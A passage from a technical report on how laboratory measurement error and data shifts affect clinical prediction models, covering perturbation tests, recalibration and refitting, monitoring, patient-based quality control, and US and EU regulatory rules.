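| Total cholesterol | 4.8% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Haemoglobin (men) | 8.5% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Triglycerides | 12.4% | 6.1% | 1.2% |

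The glucose limits are strict because the median result was 102 mg/dL, just above the cut-off of 100 for impaired fasting glucose. A population with fewer people near the cut-off would have looser limits for the same assay. The Malaysian analysers, with a median CVA of 1.7% to 1.9% for glucose, would meet the 90% limit but not the 95% limit.

Çubukçu and colleagues chose the three agreement levels arbitrarily, so the percentages are examples rather than general standards. They also treated stored results as true values, arguing that the error in them is small compared with the differences between patients. This assumption is reasonable for triglycerides but less so for the 0.3% glucose limit, which is much smaller than the error already in the data. Their simulation has no separate term for bias because they expect laboratories to correct any bias that matters medically.

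The same procedure works for a prediction model if alerts replace the clinical categories. In the hypothetical hospital, a flip rate of 1.5% corresponds to added scatter of 7.6%. Combined with the 3.5% already in the records, this allows a CVA of √(7.6² + 3.5²), or about 8.3%, which is much more than the minimum standard for creatinine allows (3.3%). The largest acceptable upward bias is about 6%. The usual bias limit is too loose for this model, because two laboratories that meet it can differ by 8%.

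### Refitting as a yardstick

Individual estimates also change when developers refit a model, even if no measurement changes. The size of that change helps in judging how large a perturbation's effect is. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, describe how to measure it with bootstrapping. Developers randomly draw as many patients as there are in the original data, allowing repeats. They rebuild the model from scratch on that sample, apply it to the original patients and repeat the process at least 200 times. The mean absolute prediction error is the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt estimates.

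Riley and Collins used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The results for models with seven inputs were:

| Model | Patients | Mean absolute prediction error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 3 |
| Logistic regression with shrinkage (LASSO) | 752 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 4.7 |
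| Random forest, trees limited to three levels | 752 | 1.9 |

Individual estimates were still uncertain with 752 patients, the minimum under the sample-size formula. For a patient whose original estimate was 40%, the rebuilt LASSO models could give estimates from about 20% to 60%.

For decisions, Riley and Collins define the classification instability index as the share of rebuilt models that place a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, use a decision flip rate that instead counts how often two refitted models disagree with each other. If a share *p* of the models places the patient above the threshold, this rate is approximately:

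2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The share of model pairs that disagree about a patient's alert cannot rise much above 50%, even if the alert depends entirely on chance. The flip rate in a perturbation test counts patients rather than pairs of models. A report should state which of these rates it gives.

Miller and Blume also separated the effect of new training data from the effect of random choices during training. In simulated data with 500 training patients, they looked at people with a true risk of 40% to 50%. When each refit used new patients, the middle 95% of estimates for these people spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for a large neural network. When only the random seed changed, the neural network's estimates spanned 14 points, while standard logistic regression gave the same estimates every time. All the models had similar accuracy. Miller and Blume describe the effect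 of the seed as comparable to that of new data, but for the neural network here, it was less than a third as large.

In the hypothetical hospital, adding 5% scatter changed the average estimate by 0.5 percentage points. That is about twice the refitting error of the largest GUSTO-I model and a quarter of the error of the model developed on 752 patients. If a model was developed on a few hundred patients, a larger development sample would improve individual estimates more than a more precise creatinine assay would.

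However, a large refitting error does not make a measurement error acceptable. A model built on 300 patients is so unstable that almost any laboratory error looks small by comparison. Refitting also shifts different patients' predictions in different directions, unlike a laboratory's bias.

### Results that look better than they are

A model that ignores an input is stable when that input changes. In the hypothetical hospital, the faulty pipeline replaced every creatinine result with the median, so adding noise to the mislabelled results would produce a flip rate of zero. The team needs a second test that changes the input enough to matter clinically. Doubling creatinine should multiply the odds of death by 2^1.5 = 2.8 in that model, and a smaller increase in the odds would reveal the fault.

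Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, describe a similar problem in language models. They rewrote clinical cases with irrelevant details, emotional language or contradictions and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer. A compressed version of the Qwen3 model did so in 2.6% of cases on one task and 5.3% on another, among the lowest rates of the seven models, but it was far worse than the leading models at extracting clinical information from the rewritten cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that its low rates reflected a loss of ability.

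Their evidence is mixed. The compressed model also answered about 98% of the cases in the first task correctly before the rewriting, so its stability there may have been genuine. The extraction score penalises long answers as well as missing information, which could account for part of the gap. They are still right that a flip rate is informative only alongside a measure of whether the model uses its inputs.

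Wu and colleagues test whether predictions change in the expected direction. For example, a higher blood pressure should not lower the estimated risk of heart disease. They tried five such rules on 61 patients from a public heart disease data set, using three models with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. When they increased ST depression, a sign on the electrocardiogram of poor blood supply to the heart, all three models lowered the estimated risk for at least 77% of patients. Reversed outcome labels may be the reason, since the pilot lists 54.5% of patients as having heart disease, compared with about 46% in the original data set. If so, the rules revealed a serious error that the AUROC could not.

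One of the five rules required the estimate to stay the same when the patient's sex changed. Sex is a real risk factor for heart disease, so violations of that rule do not indicate a fault.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a deliberate fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure value and retraining the models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007. Their filter for impossible values rejected every patient, which would have alerted a user, but the rule about blood pressure could no longer run. The experiment provides little evidence about faults that arise after deployment, because the retrained models had adapted to the reversed values. A frozen model that suddenly received negative blood pressures could do much worse.

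Arbitrary noise can also give a misleading result. Suppose a team adds noise with a standard deviation of 10% to every input. This is about three times the CVA of a typical creatinine assay and five times that of a glucose assay, but too small to represent the difference between two troponin assays. The noise also averages zero, so it doesn't simulate bias, unit errors or missing codes. A model could pass this test and still fail at a hospital whose analyser is calibrated differently.

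### What to report

The 2025 checklist by Carobene and colleagues extends an existing checklist for medical AI with six items for models that use laboratory data. At minimum, it asks authors to report:

- **Laboratory data:** the analytical method, the unit, and the instrument's manufacturer and model.
- **Variability:** the CVA, CVI and CVG of each test, their sources, and how they influenced the modelling.
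- **Context:** the LOINC code and its version, the unit in the UCUM standard, the collection time, and factors such as fasting or burst red blood cells.
- **Harmonisation:** whether the methods are standardised or harmonised, and which reference materials their calibration goes back to.
- **External validation:** whether the authors did one, and how similar the two data sets are in the meaning of their variables, their measurement procedures and their size.
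- **Traceability:** the preprocessing code, the data dictionary and the tables that link local codes to standard ones.

Authors who train a model on artificially varied data should state which inputs they changed, by how much, and what evidence supports the changes. They should also keep such data out of external validation. They can still run a perturbation test if they report the results on unchanged records as the validation and the results on changed records separately.

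The checklist would give another hospital most of what it needs to list the inputs in step 1. It does not require a perturbation test, a flip rate or a limit on acceptable change, so a model can satisfy every item and still be unstable. Authors who run the test should also report the size and source of each simulated error, the threshold, the limits and the date they set them.

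## How models are repaired and watched after deployment

When a model gives wrong estimates at a new site, the hospital can correct the inputs, adjust the estimates or refit the model. Each repair suits a different fault, and choosing the wrong one can hide the problem.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Suitable repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An assay runs a constant percentage high or low | Correct the results or update the intercept | The correction becomes an error if the laboratory recalibrates |
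| An assay is noisier than at the development site | Update the slope | The model still ranks patients less well |
| Results arrive in the wrong unit | Fix the label or the conversion | Past estimates stay wrong |
| Diagnosis codes change | Map or group the codes, then refit | Staff may still choose codes differently |

In the hypothetical hospital's model, creatinine enters as 1.5 × ln(creatinine), so results that run 8% high add 1.5 × ln(1.08) = 0.12 to each patient's linear predictor. Dividing the results by 1.08 gives the same estimates as subtracting 0.12 from the intercept if every patient has a result from that laboratory. But if the software replaces a missing result with the median creatinine, the intercept update lowers an estimate that needed no correction. Correcting the input is therefore usually better. The laboratory can measure the factor by running 40 specimens on both assays.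 If each assay has a CVA of 3.5%, the estimated difference is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points.

Recalibrating a model to fit a unit error is dangerous because it can seem to work. If every creatinine result arrives in µmol/L instead of mg/dL and the model has no cap, each linear predictor rises by 1.5 × ln(88.4) = 6.7, and an intercept update of −6.7 restores every estimate exactly. But the update stays in place when someone repairs the interface, and a patient with a true risk of 20% then gets an estimate of 0.03%. If only some results are in the wrong unit, the update distorts the estimates of patients whose results were right.

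### Updating the intercept and slope

Logistic recalibration fits a new model to local patients, with the original linear predictor as the only input:

updated linear predictor = *a* + *b* × original linear predictor

An intercept update fixes *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* recommends this update when analysts suspect that the outcome's frequency is different at the new site, and recommends estimating both *a* and *b* when the original weights may be overfitted.

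In the earlier single-input example, the correct weight falls from 0.96 to 0.6 at the noisier site, so the full version sets *b* to 0.6/0.96 = 0.625. If the new site's results also run 0.25 too high, that error adds 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to the linear predictor, so *a* is −0.15.

| Original estimate | Original linear predictor | Updated linear predictor | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | −1.92 | −1.35 | 21% |
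| 50% | 0 | −0.15 | 46% |
| 87% | 1.92 | 1.05 | 74% |

The updated estimates are right on average, but the c-statistic stays at 0.73 because the update leaves patients in the same order. Only a more precise assay or additional inputs could improve the ranking.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* illustrates the sequence with a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The calibration intercept was 1.8, so the true odds were about six times the estimated odds, and a patient with an estimated risk of 5% had a true risk of about 24%. Updating the intercept removed nearly all of the average error but left the slope wrong. Updating both the intercept and the slope gave an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 but did not improve discrimination. Any model gets these values on the patients used to recalibrate it, so they are weak evidence that the update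 worked.

Data not used for recalibration give a fairer test of the recalibrated model. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, recalibration moved one model's intercept from 0.81 to 0.04 in the data used for the update. The intercept was 0.13 in new data, so most of the improvement held.

Recalibration multiplies every weight by the same number, so it cannot repair one faulty input. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares ways of updating a model for fertility treatment. Recalibration multiplied all the weights by about 0.745, which reduced the weight for ICSI, a technique that injects a sperm into the egg, from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting the whole model changed that weight to −0.006, so ICSI no longer had an apparent advantage. If a single assay becomes noisier, recalibration also shrinks the weights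 of all the well-measured inputs.

### How many local outcomes an update needs

An older rule of thumb, cited in *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models*, is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, but that is too few to estimate the slope precisely. In an example from *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, a 95% interval of width 0.3 for the slope required 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome. With only 100 patients with the outcome, the interval would be about twice as wide, so an estimated slope of 0.8 could reflect a true slope anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. According to *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, estimating the slope takes fewer patients with the outcome when the model discriminates better or the outcome is rarer.

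The precision of an intercept update depends on the number of patients, *n*, and their risks, *p*:

standard error of the intercept ≈ 1 / √(*n* × average of *p*(1 − *p*))

In the hypothetical hospital, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.076. With 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die, the standard error of the intercept is 0.11 and its 95% interval extends 0.22 either way. An 8% creatinine bias shifts the intercept by 0.12. The hospital would need about 7,700 patients and 770 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

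Refitting all the weights usually takes even more data. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* calculated that 293 events were needed to update a model with 19 candidate inputs. For the neonatal models, which had ten parameters, the same kind of calculation showed that only about 32 deaths were needed, because the original models explained an unusually large share of the variation in outcomes.

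### Recalibration or refitting

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested several ways to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on US patients from 2007 to 2009 and applied it to 10,948 patients who received transplants from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% to 13.2% between the two periods. Each update used only the patients added since the last one, with about 60 deaths a quarter. One strategy, the closed testing procedure, uses a series of statistical tests to choose between no update, recalibration and refitting.

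| Strategy | Quarterly updates: AUROC, slope | Updates every two years: AUROC, slope |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.603, 0.79 | 0.603, 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.605, 0.76 | 0.605, 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.601, 0.77 | 0.605, 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.575, 0.12 | 0.602, 0.58 |
| Refit all weights | 0.570, 0.02 | 0.601, 0.57 |

Quarterly refitting estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, and the resulting calibration slope was 0.02, so differences between patients' estimates were almost meaningless. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, while quarterly refitting left it at 0.118. Refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score when each quarterly update also included the previous seven quarters.

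The simulation favored frequent updates because it updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, whereas a hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived. The original model also discriminated poorly, so there was little useful information for refitting.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,592 combinations of sample size and differences between a target population and a related one in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. Models built on data from both populations and then recalibrated to the target often did better than models built on the target data alone. Updating only the intercept worked poorly when the link between inputs and outcome differed between the populations, and updating the slope as well gave more variable calibration. The most consistent method gave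 patients from the related population more weight the more they resembled the target patients. The simulation did not include measurement error directly, but noisier measurement weakens the link between an input and the outcome, and updating only the intercept worked poorly when that link differed.

Any update based on outcomes can also make a model underestimate the risk of patients who benefit from treatment. Suppose a model alerts a specialist team when a patient's predicted risk of death reaches 20%, and the team's care lowers mortality from 24% to 18% in one group. After recalibration to these outcomes, the model estimates 18% for similar patients and no longer alerts the team, although they still need its care.

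### Training on several hospitals

A model trained at several hospitals can learn which relationships hold across them. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals with a neural network that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training first on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the difference between the two gains was well within the margin of error. Adding more community data consistently made predictions worse at academic hospitals.

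Domain generalisation methods go further and penalise a model for relying on relationships that vary between training sites. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied one such method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases on three continents. Anchor regression minimises the usual squared error plus a penalty for each site:

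penalty = (γ − 1) × number of observations × (average error at the site)²

With γ = 1 there is no penalty. With γ = 5, a site with 1,000 observations and an average error of 0.1 adds 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 40 to the total. A creatinine assay that runs high at one site produces such an error, so the penalty reduces the model's reliance on creatinine. In the limit of very large γ, a model whose only input was creatinine would give it zero weight, since no other weight would keep the average error equal at every site. The penalty therefore makes the model more robust to measurement differences but less accurate at sites where the measurement is good.

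The method cut the squared error in predicting creatinine a day ahead by only about 1% at several sites and 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. At some sites, this matched the gain from doubling the number of local patients. The best γ was hard to choose in advance, because leaving out one training site at a time selected values that were too low for the most unusual hospitals. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends anchor regression to protect against changes in the amount of noise as well as in the average, so it better matches differences in assay precision. These methods learn from differences between the training sites, whereas noise-augmented training, as in the COVID-19 experiment, needs an estimate of the noise in advance.

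### One portable model or local versions

Londschien and colleagues also measured how many local patients a hospital needs before outside data stops helping. For most of the adult databases, a model trained elsewhere was as accurate as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Refitting the outside model on local data worked best when the number of local patients was intermediate, and outside data added nothing once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients. For predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, the outside model was only as accurate as one trained on about 100 local patients.

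One way to refit tree-based models is to keep every split and update only the estimates at the ends of the branches. This needs data from fewer patients than learning new splits, but it cannot repair a unit error that puts all patients on the same side of a split.

A single model shared across hospitals can learn from more outcomes, has one set of weights to check, and produces estimates that mean the same thing everywhere. These benefits matter most for a shared transplant list, where separate local formulas would give equally sick patients different priorities. For such a list, it is better to make the laboratories' measurements agree than to adjust the formula at each site. Local versions can adapt to a hospital's coding habits and testing routines, but each needs its own validation, and a small hospital may have too few outcomes to fit one.

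A common compromise is to use the same weights at every site but give each site its own baseline. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a breast cancer model tested in eight countries, whose calibration slope in a new country was expected to fall between 0.41 and 1.58. It argues that discarding such a model would be premature, because simple recalibration often improves performance. Developers can also leave out inputs that behave differently between sites. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* warns that this can improve calibration but worsen discrimination, and gives D-dimer as an example.

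### Monitoring without waiting for outcomes

Outcomes arrive late, so a hospital also needs daily or weekly checks on the data that enter the model:

- **Input distributions:** the median and spread of each test, separately for each site and analyser, which can reveal a bias or a wrong unit.
- **Missing-unit rate:** the share of results without a unit, which often rises after a change of interface.
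- **Unseen-code rate:** the share of diagnosis and test codes that the model has no input for. It would have jumped to nearly 100% of new diagnoses in October 2015.
- **Alert rate:** the share of patients above the threshold, which reflects the combined effect of all the inputs.

*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* likewise recommends monitoring new and deprecated ICD codes alongside shifts in the data.

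Checks closer to the fault detect it sooner. The table shows how many patients the hypothetical hospital needs for an 80% chance of detecting an 8% creatinine bias, assuming that the patient mix is stable, staff know the normal values exactly, and the logarithm of creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Signal | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Average of ln(creatinine) | About 330 |
| Alert rate, rising from 13.8% to 15.8% | About 2,300 |
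| Deaths compared with estimates | About 7,700, plus a 30-day wait |

A check on the model's output can miss a change in one input. Subasri and colleagues compared the distribution of their model's outputs for new patients with that for earlier patients. The comparison flagged changes at one hospital in the number of tests for D-dimer and for BNP, a marker of heart failure, but missed a switch to high-sensitivity troponin at two others. The model may have relied so little on troponin that the switch did not harm its estimates, but staff would still have wanted to know about it.

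Subasri and colleagues also used the detector to trigger retraining and report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That gain is hard to believe because the AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less. The same model reached 0.75 to 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the team reported. An improvement is plausible, but its size needs confirmation.

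### False alarms from changes in patient mix

If creatinine averages 1.4 mg/dL in inpatients and 1.0 mg/dL in outpatients, an increase in the inpatient share of tests from 30% to 40% raises the overall average from 1.12 to 1.16 mg/dL, or 3.6%. An assay bias near the desirable limit of 4.1% would shift the average by a similar amount. Tracking inpatients and outpatients separately keeps this change in patient mix from causing a false alarm.

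Frequent testing also produces alarms by chance. A hospital group that checks 50 inputs at seven sites every day, with a significance threshold of 0.01, should expect 3.5 false alarms a day even if nothing changes. Staff can reduce false alarms by flagging only changes that last several days and are large enough to affect the model's alerts.

An assay fault usually starts on a particular day, affects one test and appears in every ward that the analyser serves. A change in patients more often affects several related tests at once, such as creatinine and urea. Staff can settle doubtful cases by measuring control material or sending stored specimens to another laboratory.

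### Quality control on patient results

Laboratories can apply the same idea to their own analysers. Patient-based real-time quality control tracks a running average of patients' results between the scheduled measurements of control material. One common version is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA):

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × previous average

A large λ detects big errors quickly, but a small λ is needed to detect small ones. The average's standard deviation is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single result, which is 90% for λ = 0.9 and 7% for λ = 0.01. In the hypothetical hospital, an 8% creatinine bias equals only 15% of the standard deviation between patients, so random variation hides it with the larger λ, and detecting it with the smaller one takes hundreds of results.

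Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, tested three such methods on six thyroid and clotting tests, including prothrombin time, from which laboratories calculate the INR. The methods generally detected at least 85% of simulated biases, with false-positive rates below 0.2%. With the EWMA, the median delay was no more than seven results. But the simulated biases ranged from 10% to 90%, and the best λ for five of the six tests was 0.9, so the study provides little evidence about biases of a few percent. The reported delays are also too short, because an alarm required five consecutive results beyond the limit and the team dated the alarm to the first of them.

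Adjusting for patient mix makes small biases easier to find. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) describes a simulation with a creatinine bias of 12%. The best conventional method detected the bias after about 200 patients' results, compared with 56 after adjustment for sex, department, diagnosis and inpatient status. Patient-based methods remain unsuitable for rarely ordered tests and usually miss errors that affect a single specimen. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) adds that season, referral patterns and ordering habits disturb these methods, and that AI versions may learn patterns specific to one laboratory.

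These alarms protect a prediction model only if the laboratory passes them on to the model's owners. The owners also need notice of new reagent lots, recalibrations and changes of analyser, so that they can check the model's inputs on the day of the change.

### Mapping shifts over time

Fernández-Narro used a projection method to show how a whole data set changes over time. The software divides records into time batches, estimates the distribution of the data in each batch and measures the difference between each pair of batches. It then plots each batch as a point, with similar batches close together. A gradual trend appears as a path, an abrupt change as a gap, and a seasonal pattern as a loop.

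For the Boston hospital's records, the yearly points formed one group before the switch to ICD-10 and another after it, with a transition between them. Separate plots for each input showed which code chapters had shifted. The method can detect a change in the inputs without outcome data, but it needs outcome data to detect a change in the link between inputs and outcome.

The plot can miss small faults. To make the calculation manageable, the study compressed 61 inputs into three dimensions that kept only 15% of the variation, and a shift in one laboratory test could easily fall in the other 85%. A second compression method gave the same two groups, so the result for the coding switch is sound. The plot also does not show why a batch has moved. A new clinic or an epidemic can create a gap too, so the checks on patient mix described above are still needed after an alarm. The method works best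 as a periodic review alongside daily checks on each input.

### What to do when a check fails

The software can reject the value, withhold the estimate or show it with a warning.

Rejecting a value prevents an absurd estimate, but the model then treats the result as missing. In the hypothetical hospital, this hid kidney failure. If the model has a missingness flag, it may also treat the missing result as a sign that doctors saw no reason to order the test.

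Withholding the estimate avoids false reassurance but also loses correct alerts. The hypothetical model alerts staff to 470 of the 1,000 patients who die. If checks fail at random for 5% of patients and the software withholds their estimates, about 24 of those alerts are lost. The hospital needs another way to assess patients without estimates, such as a nurse's review. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off entirely during the COVID-19 pandemic because the patient population had changed.

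A warning keeps the information available, but a busy doctor must then judge how much a doubtful creatinine value matters. Staff who see many unnecessary warnings may also start to ignore them.

When an input is doubtful, software can decide whether to show the risk estimate by calculating it for the lowest and highest plausible values of that input. Suppose the plausible range for creatinine is 0.5 to 4.0 mg/dL and the alert threshold is 20%. A patient whose risk is 2% at a creatinine of 1.0 reaches only 14% at 4.0, so no plausible value would trigger an alert and the software can show the estimate with a note. A patient whose risk is 10% at 1.0 reaches 47% at 4.0, which is above the threshold, so the software should withhold the estimate and request a repeat test.

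### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prediction software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Once the FDA has cleared a device, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

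Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to avoid repeated submissions to the FDA by including a predetermined change control plan in the original one. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks. It can cover updates for individual sites, so a manufacturer could specify in advance how it will recalibrate a model at each hospital. Subasri and colleagues wrote that regulators had not clearly defined which parts of a continually updated system may change after authorisation. A predetermined plan settles this only for the changes it lists.

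The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use, and it requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. A hospital that modifies a commercial model in a way that may affect the model's compliance can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Hospitals that build devices for their own use are partly exempt, but their devices must still meet the general safety and performance requirements.

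The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. These systems must be accurate and robust throughout their life and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. One accepted way to achieve robustness is a fail-safe plan, such as withholding an estimate. Hospitals must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A change to a system does not require a new assessment if the provider defined it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

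As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the date in the current text. Neither the American nor the European rules set a maximum flip rate, and each manufacturer has to justify its own limits.
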